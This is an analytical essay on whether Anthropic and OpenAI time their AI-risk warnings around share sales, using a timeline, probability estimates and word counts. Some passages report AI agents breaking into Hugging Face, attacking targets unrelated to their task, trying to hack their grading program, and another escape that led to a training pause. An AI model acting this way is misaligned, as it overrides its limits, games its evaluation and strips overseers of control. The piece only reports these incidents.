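Anthropic had some reason to expect trouble, as it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow certain military uses of its models. Platformer reports that the company briefed senior officials on Mythos's offensive abilities before the April announcement, so it knew the government was paying attention. On June 2, an executive order set up federal screening of some advanced models before release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, though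 it's unclear how long before the order those requests came. The technology analyst David Linthicum, quoted by Fortune (2026), thought the regulatory risk was obvious, but he said so after the ban.

The order would have been hard to predict. It came three days after a launch whose safeguards the government had helped test, and it barred some of Anthropic's own staff. If Anthropic had thought in April that there was a 5% chance of an order costing it $250 million, the expected cost would have been $12.5 million, less than the likely cost of the credits. The warning may not have caused the ban. The Stimson Center describes concerns that the government was using safety measures to discipline a company it regarded as uncooperative, and the dispute between the government and Anthropic began before the Mythos announcement.

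The order makes future warnings more informative, because a laboratory that announces a dangerous model now knows that officials may stop it from selling the model. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The risk of losing sales may also persuade some laboratories to say nothing.

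### The missing evidence about belief

The warning was promotional only if Anthropic would have issued it regardless of its test results. Anthropic's treatment of its other models is some evidence that it would not have. It limited Mythos Preview to selected partners but released Opus 4.7 to the public nine days after the Mythos announcement and Opus 4.8 in May. On one test of the ability to exploit flaws, cited by Mosk, Opus 4.8 scored 38 and Mythos Preview scored 57, so the restricted model was the one that tested as more dangerous. But Anthropic might have made the same choice for marketing reasons, since the most dangerous model was also the most impressive and the best candidate for a dramatic announcement.

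Anthropic probably believed that Mythos would be dangerous in the hands of criminals. Its partners had begun to act on the danger before the publicity, outside tests supported much of what Anthropic had claimed, and the company accepted safeguards that irritated its customers. This evidence reveals little about whether its leaders believe that AI could cause human extinction, and it doesn't rule out that they expected to profit from the warning.

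Documents that would settle more of this are still private. Messages from February and March could show who first proposed restricting the model, and whether the safety team's test results came before the publicity plan. Sales forecasts from the same weeks would show how much revenue the executives thought they were giving up, and whether they had enough computing power for a general release anyway. Investors' notes from the May funding round could show whether Mythos affected the price they paid.

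## When AI labs have warned: the record from 2015 to 2026

AI labs and their founders warned about AI long before Mythos. The table lists their best-known warnings alongside corporate events, political moments and new evidence of danger from around the same time.

| Date | Warning | Corporate events | Politics and new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Sam Altman calls superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence | OpenAI founded ten months later | None obvious |
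| February 14, 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full version of GPT-2 | OpenAI announces a for-profit arm 25 days later | OpenAI's own tests of the model |
| May 30, 2023 | Heads of three laboratories sign a statement on extinction | Anthropic raised $450 million a week earlier | Altman testified to the US Senate two weeks earlier |
| November 2025 | OpenAI warns about superintelligence | OpenAI restructured on October 28 | None obvious |
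| January 26, 2026 | Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology* | Anthropic raises $30 billion 17 days later | None obvious |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos | Partner program starts the same day | Anthropic's tests of the model |
| June 4, 2026 | Anthropic calls for the option of a pause | Draft S-1 submitted three days earlier | Executive order on AI two days earlier |
| June 8, 2026 | OpenAI calls for a body that could slow AI development | Draft S-1 submitted the same day | Same executive order |
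| June 10, 2026 | Amodei calls for binding regulation | Fable launched the day before | Anthropic's legislative proposal |
| September 12, 2026 | Amodei calls for an immediate slowdown | Public S-1 follows 44 days later | Models' break-ins, staff resignations |
| November 30, 2026 | OpenAI and Amodei each propose limits on AI progress | Anthropic's shares began trading 11 days earlier | Amodei's outline for legislation |
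| December 5, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI disclose weaknesses in cryptography | Anthropic's shares began trading 16 days earlier | US government announcement three days earlier |

### Before there was a product

In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was running Y Combinator, a startup investor, and had no AI model to sell. That May, he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

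Altman's private message to Musk broadly matches his public one, and both predate OpenAI. But Musk was already alarmed about AI and became one of OpenAI's main funders, so Altman had a reason to sound worried when writing to him.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. He was then at Google, where he helped write a paper about AI accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. The paper is good evidence that he cared about safety when he had no company to promote, but weaker evidence that he expected a catastrophe, because he and his co-authors deliberately concentrated on ordinary accidents.

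In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passages of text, saying that people could use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The danger therefore seems to have been smaller than OpenAI feared, but that doesn't make the warning insincere. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, but it needed money. It announced a for-profit arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

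By 2023, OpenAI was selling access to its models. In February, Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* warned of misuse, "drastic accidents" and disruption to society. OpenAI released GPT-4 18 days later. In May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit them to any action, and hundreds of academics with no model to sell also signed it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized and published the statement, so its date is weak evidence about the laboratories.

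### Warnings around the share sales

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public.

Much of the paper would interest an investor. It reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its software, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a test where models tried to make a small training program run faster, the average speedup had risen from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

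But Anthropic also called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In another test, Anthropic's best model suggested a better next step in 64% of 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic added in a footnote that when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A company writing purely to impress investors would have little reason to include these qualifications. Most of the figures were from March to May, so new evidence could also explain why the paper came out in June.

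OpenAI raised concerns about recursive self-improvement before Anthropic did. It published them in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

OpenAI submitted its draft S-1, a filing for a share sale, on June 8. The same day, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organization that could coordinate action such as slowing AI development. Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had suggested an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The filing therefore can't explain why OpenAI first made the proposal, though it might explain why Altman repeated it that day.

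Two days later, Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that the government should be able to block the release of dangerous models and comparing this to aircraft regulation. The executive order earlier that month had given the government no such power, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Amodei had also asked for protections against arbitrary decisions, so Anthropic could object to the June 12 order against its own models without contradicting him.

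The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* argues that a company can call for coordination without giving anything up, and that its launches and share-sale filings show its real commitments. It also concedes that both companies may believe their warnings and want rules that apply equally to their competitors.

By September there was more evidence of danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

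Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei made this appeal, Anthropic was winning the AI race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the leader. Amodei's record fits this self-interested explanation, since he wrote in the essay containing his appeal that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. His own explanation was that researchers had little to learn from the models of 2023, which could not yet act as coherent agents or deceive people in significant ways. His change of mind is consistent with both explanations, so it does not favor either. Support for a slowdown while Anthropic was behind would be better evidence of sincerity.

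That same weekend, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called it an "ill-advised moment" because of concerns about safety. If Altman thought alarm about AI would raise OpenAI's share price, September was a strange time to postpone the sale. But he may have been trying to make a delay that was already happening look better. Three days earlier, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) had reported that OpenAI's timetable was slipping toward the next year.

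The two companies again made similar proposals on the same day, November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. OpenAI gave up very little by making a proposal without those details.

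Amodei's essay that day outlined a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had already sold its shares, so it had less to gain from exciting investors than in June, though its employees still owned shares and the company might want to sell more. Amodei also called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although in its June paper Anthropic had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The share sale doesn't easily explain this difference, because he had already written in September that pacing did not mean halting.

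On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery makes both companies' models look impressive, but a joint statement gives neither company an advantage over the other. They also said there was no immediate threat to the public, which someone trying to spread alarm would have left out. Both companies were moving their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Moving sooner costs money, and they would have little reason to hurry if they thought the weaknesses were unimportant. The date of the announcement is poor evidence of what they believed, because they consulted the government about what to disclose and when.

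### Do warnings cluster before share sales?

None of Anthropic's warnings in the table came in the three weeks before its draft S-1, its public filing or its first day of trading. Its June warnings came just after the draft, and OpenAI's June warning came on the day of its own draft. The dates don't clearly show that the companies were using these warnings to raise their share prices.

A critic could reasonably choose a longer window, since a company may want to impress investors throughout the months before a sale. Anthropic submitted its draft 171 days before its shares began trading, and three of its seven 2026 warnings in the table fall in that period. The period covers about half the days from January 1 to December 5, so three or four warnings would fall in it by chance.

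This is not strong evidence of restraint either, because the quiet period would push warnings away from the public filing regardless of what the company wanted. The table also leaves out many smaller warnings, including the safety reports that accompany new models.

The broader claim that warnings cluster around corporate events of all kinds is harder to test, because a large laboratory has so many events that the windows around them can cover most of the year. If a laboratory had a total of ten launches, funding rounds and filings in a year, three-week windows that didn't overlap would cover 30 of the 52 weeks, or 58%. About seven of 12 warnings published on random dates would fall inside one of those windows.

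Even 10 of 12 would not be very surprising. The chance of at least that many is

66 × 0.577¹⁰ × 0.423² + 12 × 0.577¹¹ × 0.423 + 0.577¹² ≈ 6%.

The three terms are the chances of exactly 10, 11 and 12 warnings falling inside a window.

| Warnings inside a window, out of 12 | Chance of at least this many on random dates |
|---|---|
| 8 | 37% |
| 9 | 18% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 11 | 1.3% |
| 12 | 0.1% |

Among five such laboratories, there would be about a 27% chance that at least one had 10 or more warnings inside its windows by luck.

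These figures are valid only if the laboratory chooses each date independently, but warnings are often published close together. Anthropic published two in six days in June, during the same debate over regulation. If the 12 warnings were six pairs, each published within a single week, then 10 of 12 inside the windows would amount to five of six pairs, and the probability of at least that many falling inside by chance would rise from 6% to 20%.

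### Counting words about risk

The Financial Times compared how often Anthropic and OpenAI talk about danger, in an article that Ars Technica republished as *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The newspaper collected official statements, social media posts and articles by each company or its chief executive, and counted words from lists of terms such as "harmful", "dangerous" and "misaligned". In 2026, about 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 at OpenAI. Anthropic's rate was roughly half what it was in the same period of 2023.

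Both findings are some evidence against the theory that share sales drive the warnings. The companies submitted their draft filings a week apart, yet one used risk-related words eight times as often as the other. If the coming share sales were the main reason for such language, the rates should have been closer. Anthropic also had far more to gain from investors in 2026 than in 2023, but used these words less often. Still, the gap between the companies might exist because alarm suits Anthropic's brand better than OpenAI's, and a comparison of two years can't show whether Anthropic's rate rose in the weeks before it filed.

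A company can also publish more warnings while its rate of warning falls. Suppose it publishes 10,000 words in one year, including 100 about risk, and 40,000 words three years later, including 200 about risk. The rate has halved from 10 to 5 per 1,000 words, although the company has written twice as much about risk. This could easily happen at a company that has begun to publish many product announcements and customer stories.

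The comparison also depends on which words are counted. Anthropic used "vulnerability" 128 times in 2026 and OpenAI used it 10 times, a ratio of almost 13 to 1. For "safeguard", the ratio was less than 4 to 1 (121 to 33). Neither word necessarily signals a warning. A company that writes "our safeguards worked" is reassuring people, and one that writes "our model found a vulnerability" may be advertising. Counting words also doesn't distinguish "the risk is low" from "the risk is extinction".

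The newspaper also used software to rate how positive or negative the language was. Both companies' language was mostly positive, though Anthropic's was less so. In April 2025, more than a year before it filed to sell shares, Anthropic published a news item about rare AI behavior, such as sabotage. That item had about three times as much negative language as Amodei's long essay of June 10.

### Forecasts of job losses

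One might also expect a lab to soften its predictions of job losses before a share sale, because such predictions frighten voters and customers' employees, even though they may please investors. A $30 trillion market presumably requires AI to do much of the work that people are now paid to do.

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The Irish Times (2026) lists large-scale job losses among the dangers in his January 2026 essay. On June 10, nine days after the draft filing, he wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss. He proposed wage insurance and, if the demand for labor fell permanently, long-term income support for many workers. He also denied trying to be a "prophet of doom". He was still warning about job losses, but the main text on jobs contained no forecast as specific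 as the one from 2025.

OpenAI's language changed more. In November 2025 it warned that the economic transition "may be very difficult in some ways" and that the basic bargain between society and workers might have to change (Rediff, 2025). The plan that Altman and Pachocki published on the day of the draft filing didn't mention unemployment. They wrote that OpenAI didn't want a future in which everything was automated, and that people would become more important as AI improved.

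Altman's tone on superintelligence had already changed. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* found much softer language than before in a statement he published in April 2026, six weeks before the filing. Two or three documents are too few to connect the change to the share sale, and a company's general plan may discuss jobs less than a post about superintelligence. But if OpenAI thought alarm would help it sell shares, one would expect his language to have become more alarming.

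### Admissions that embarrass the company

The labs' warnings differ in how flattering they are to the company. A rough test is whether a competitor's sales staff would want to show the warning to customers. They would have little reason to mention that Anthropic's model was the best at finding software flaws, but they might mention that OpenAI's models had attacked another company.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their performance. The incident was partly flattering to OpenAI because it showed that the models were skilled hackers, but it also showed that OpenAI had lost control of them. The break-in appears to have happened that same month, so OpenAI probably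 disclosed it within a few weeks, whereas Google took about seven months to disclose the Google+ flaw.

How much this counts in OpenAI's favor depends on whether it could have kept quiet. If 60% of laboratories that believe AI is dangerous would admit to an incident nobody else knew about, compared with 20% of those that don't, an admission would raise the chance that a laboratory is sincere from 50% to 75%. But Hugging Face could have reported the attack itself. If that possibility would lead 95% of sincere laboratories and 90% of the others to admit it, an admission would raise the chance from 50% to only 51%.

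OpenAI's later conduct is a little more informative. The company could have stopped talking about the break-in, but *Introducing AI Futures* cited it again as an example of a danger that doesn't come from malicious people. However, a company can also use an embarrassing incident to its advantage. In its November proposal, OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training after another escape "at a real competitive cost", and argued for shared rules so that careful laboratories would not fall behind.

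Amodei acknowledged Anthropic's own incidents in September but called them less severe than OpenAI's. His essay therefore took most of its evidence from a competitor's failure, which embarrassed Anthropic less than dwelling on its own would have.

Outsiders can't measure the lag for the cryptographic weaknesses. The companies said only that they had found them "in recent months", and Lü (2026), in *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明*, reports that they are withholding the date along with their methods. A drug maker that hid the date it learned of a side effect would look suspicious, but here some delay protects the public, because anyone who learned how to exploit the weaknesses could attack systems that still depend on the old standards. The companies say they reported their findings to the government promptly, so the government should know the dates.

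### What employees believe

Staff at the laboratories also spoke publicly in September. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on September 7 or 8 (news reports differ). He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and urged other researchers to consider whether to keep doing the work.

In the post where he estimated the risk, Evan Hubinger also agreed with Coxon that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, a second researcher who resigned that week, described safety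 staff who felt their companies were trapped in a race (Choe, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*).

These statements are good evidence that some of the staff are sincere. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger criticized his employer's progress while still working there, weeks before it was due to sell shares. A marketing department would probably not have written that the company had no plan for its most serious problem. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low, so he wasn't advertising Anthropic's current products. Employees with shares might profit if such warnings excited investors, but they could also lose money if the warnings frightened investors or led to stricter rules.

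It's harder to infer what Anthropic's executives believe. People who worry about AI are more likely to take jobs on safety teams, so those teams aren't a fair sample of the company. Marks's remark about senior employees would connect the safety teams' views to those of the executives, but it was his impression, not a survey. Anthropic's spokesperson defended the company's safeguards and said it had always been open about "unprecedented risks". Executives who share Hubinger's fears could have approved that reply, but so could executives who just wanted to avoid a public argument with their own staff.

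Concern about extinction also extends well beyond companies selling shares. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Only about 17% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. But most respondents answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many had nothing to gain from frightening investors.

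In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research. Constantin counts 1,134 signatories and Nolan more than 1,300, perhaps because they counted at different times. Some signatories worked at Meta, which went public in 2012, so an upcoming IPO can't explain why they signed. However, signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

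### What a proper study would need

A list of famous warnings can't show whether AI labs time their warnings to suit themselves, since a warning may be famous partly because it coincided with a big launch. A better study would first define a warning, for example as any official statement that mentions deaths, loss of control or attacks on essential services. The researchers would use that definition to finalize their list before looking at the corporate calendar. People who didn't know the dates would then rate how severe each warning was and whether it made the company look good.

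As in any test against incentives, the researchers would also have to set their time windows and predictions in advance and compare each laboratory with its rivals. They would count a burst of related statements as one, and compare the laboratories with academics who study the same dangers.

They would also need to know when each laboratory obtained the evidence behind its warnings. If a company finished a worrying test on May 28 and published the result on June 4, a share-sale filing on June 1 would be a weak explanation for the publication date. If the company had held the result since January, there would be more reason to suspect that the filing influenced the timing. Laboratories could make this easier to judge by dating the tests they describe, as Anthropic did for several results in its June paper.

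The study would also need many more warnings than the table contains. Suppose a laboratory favors its windows and places 75% of its warnings inside them, compared with the 58% expected if the dates were random. With 12 warnings, researchers would need to find at least 11 inside the windows to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%. The laboratory would produce that many only 16% of the time, so the study would usually miss the pattern. With 60 independent warnings, the study would detect it about 85% of the time, but a laboratory that issued one warning a month would take five years to produce them.
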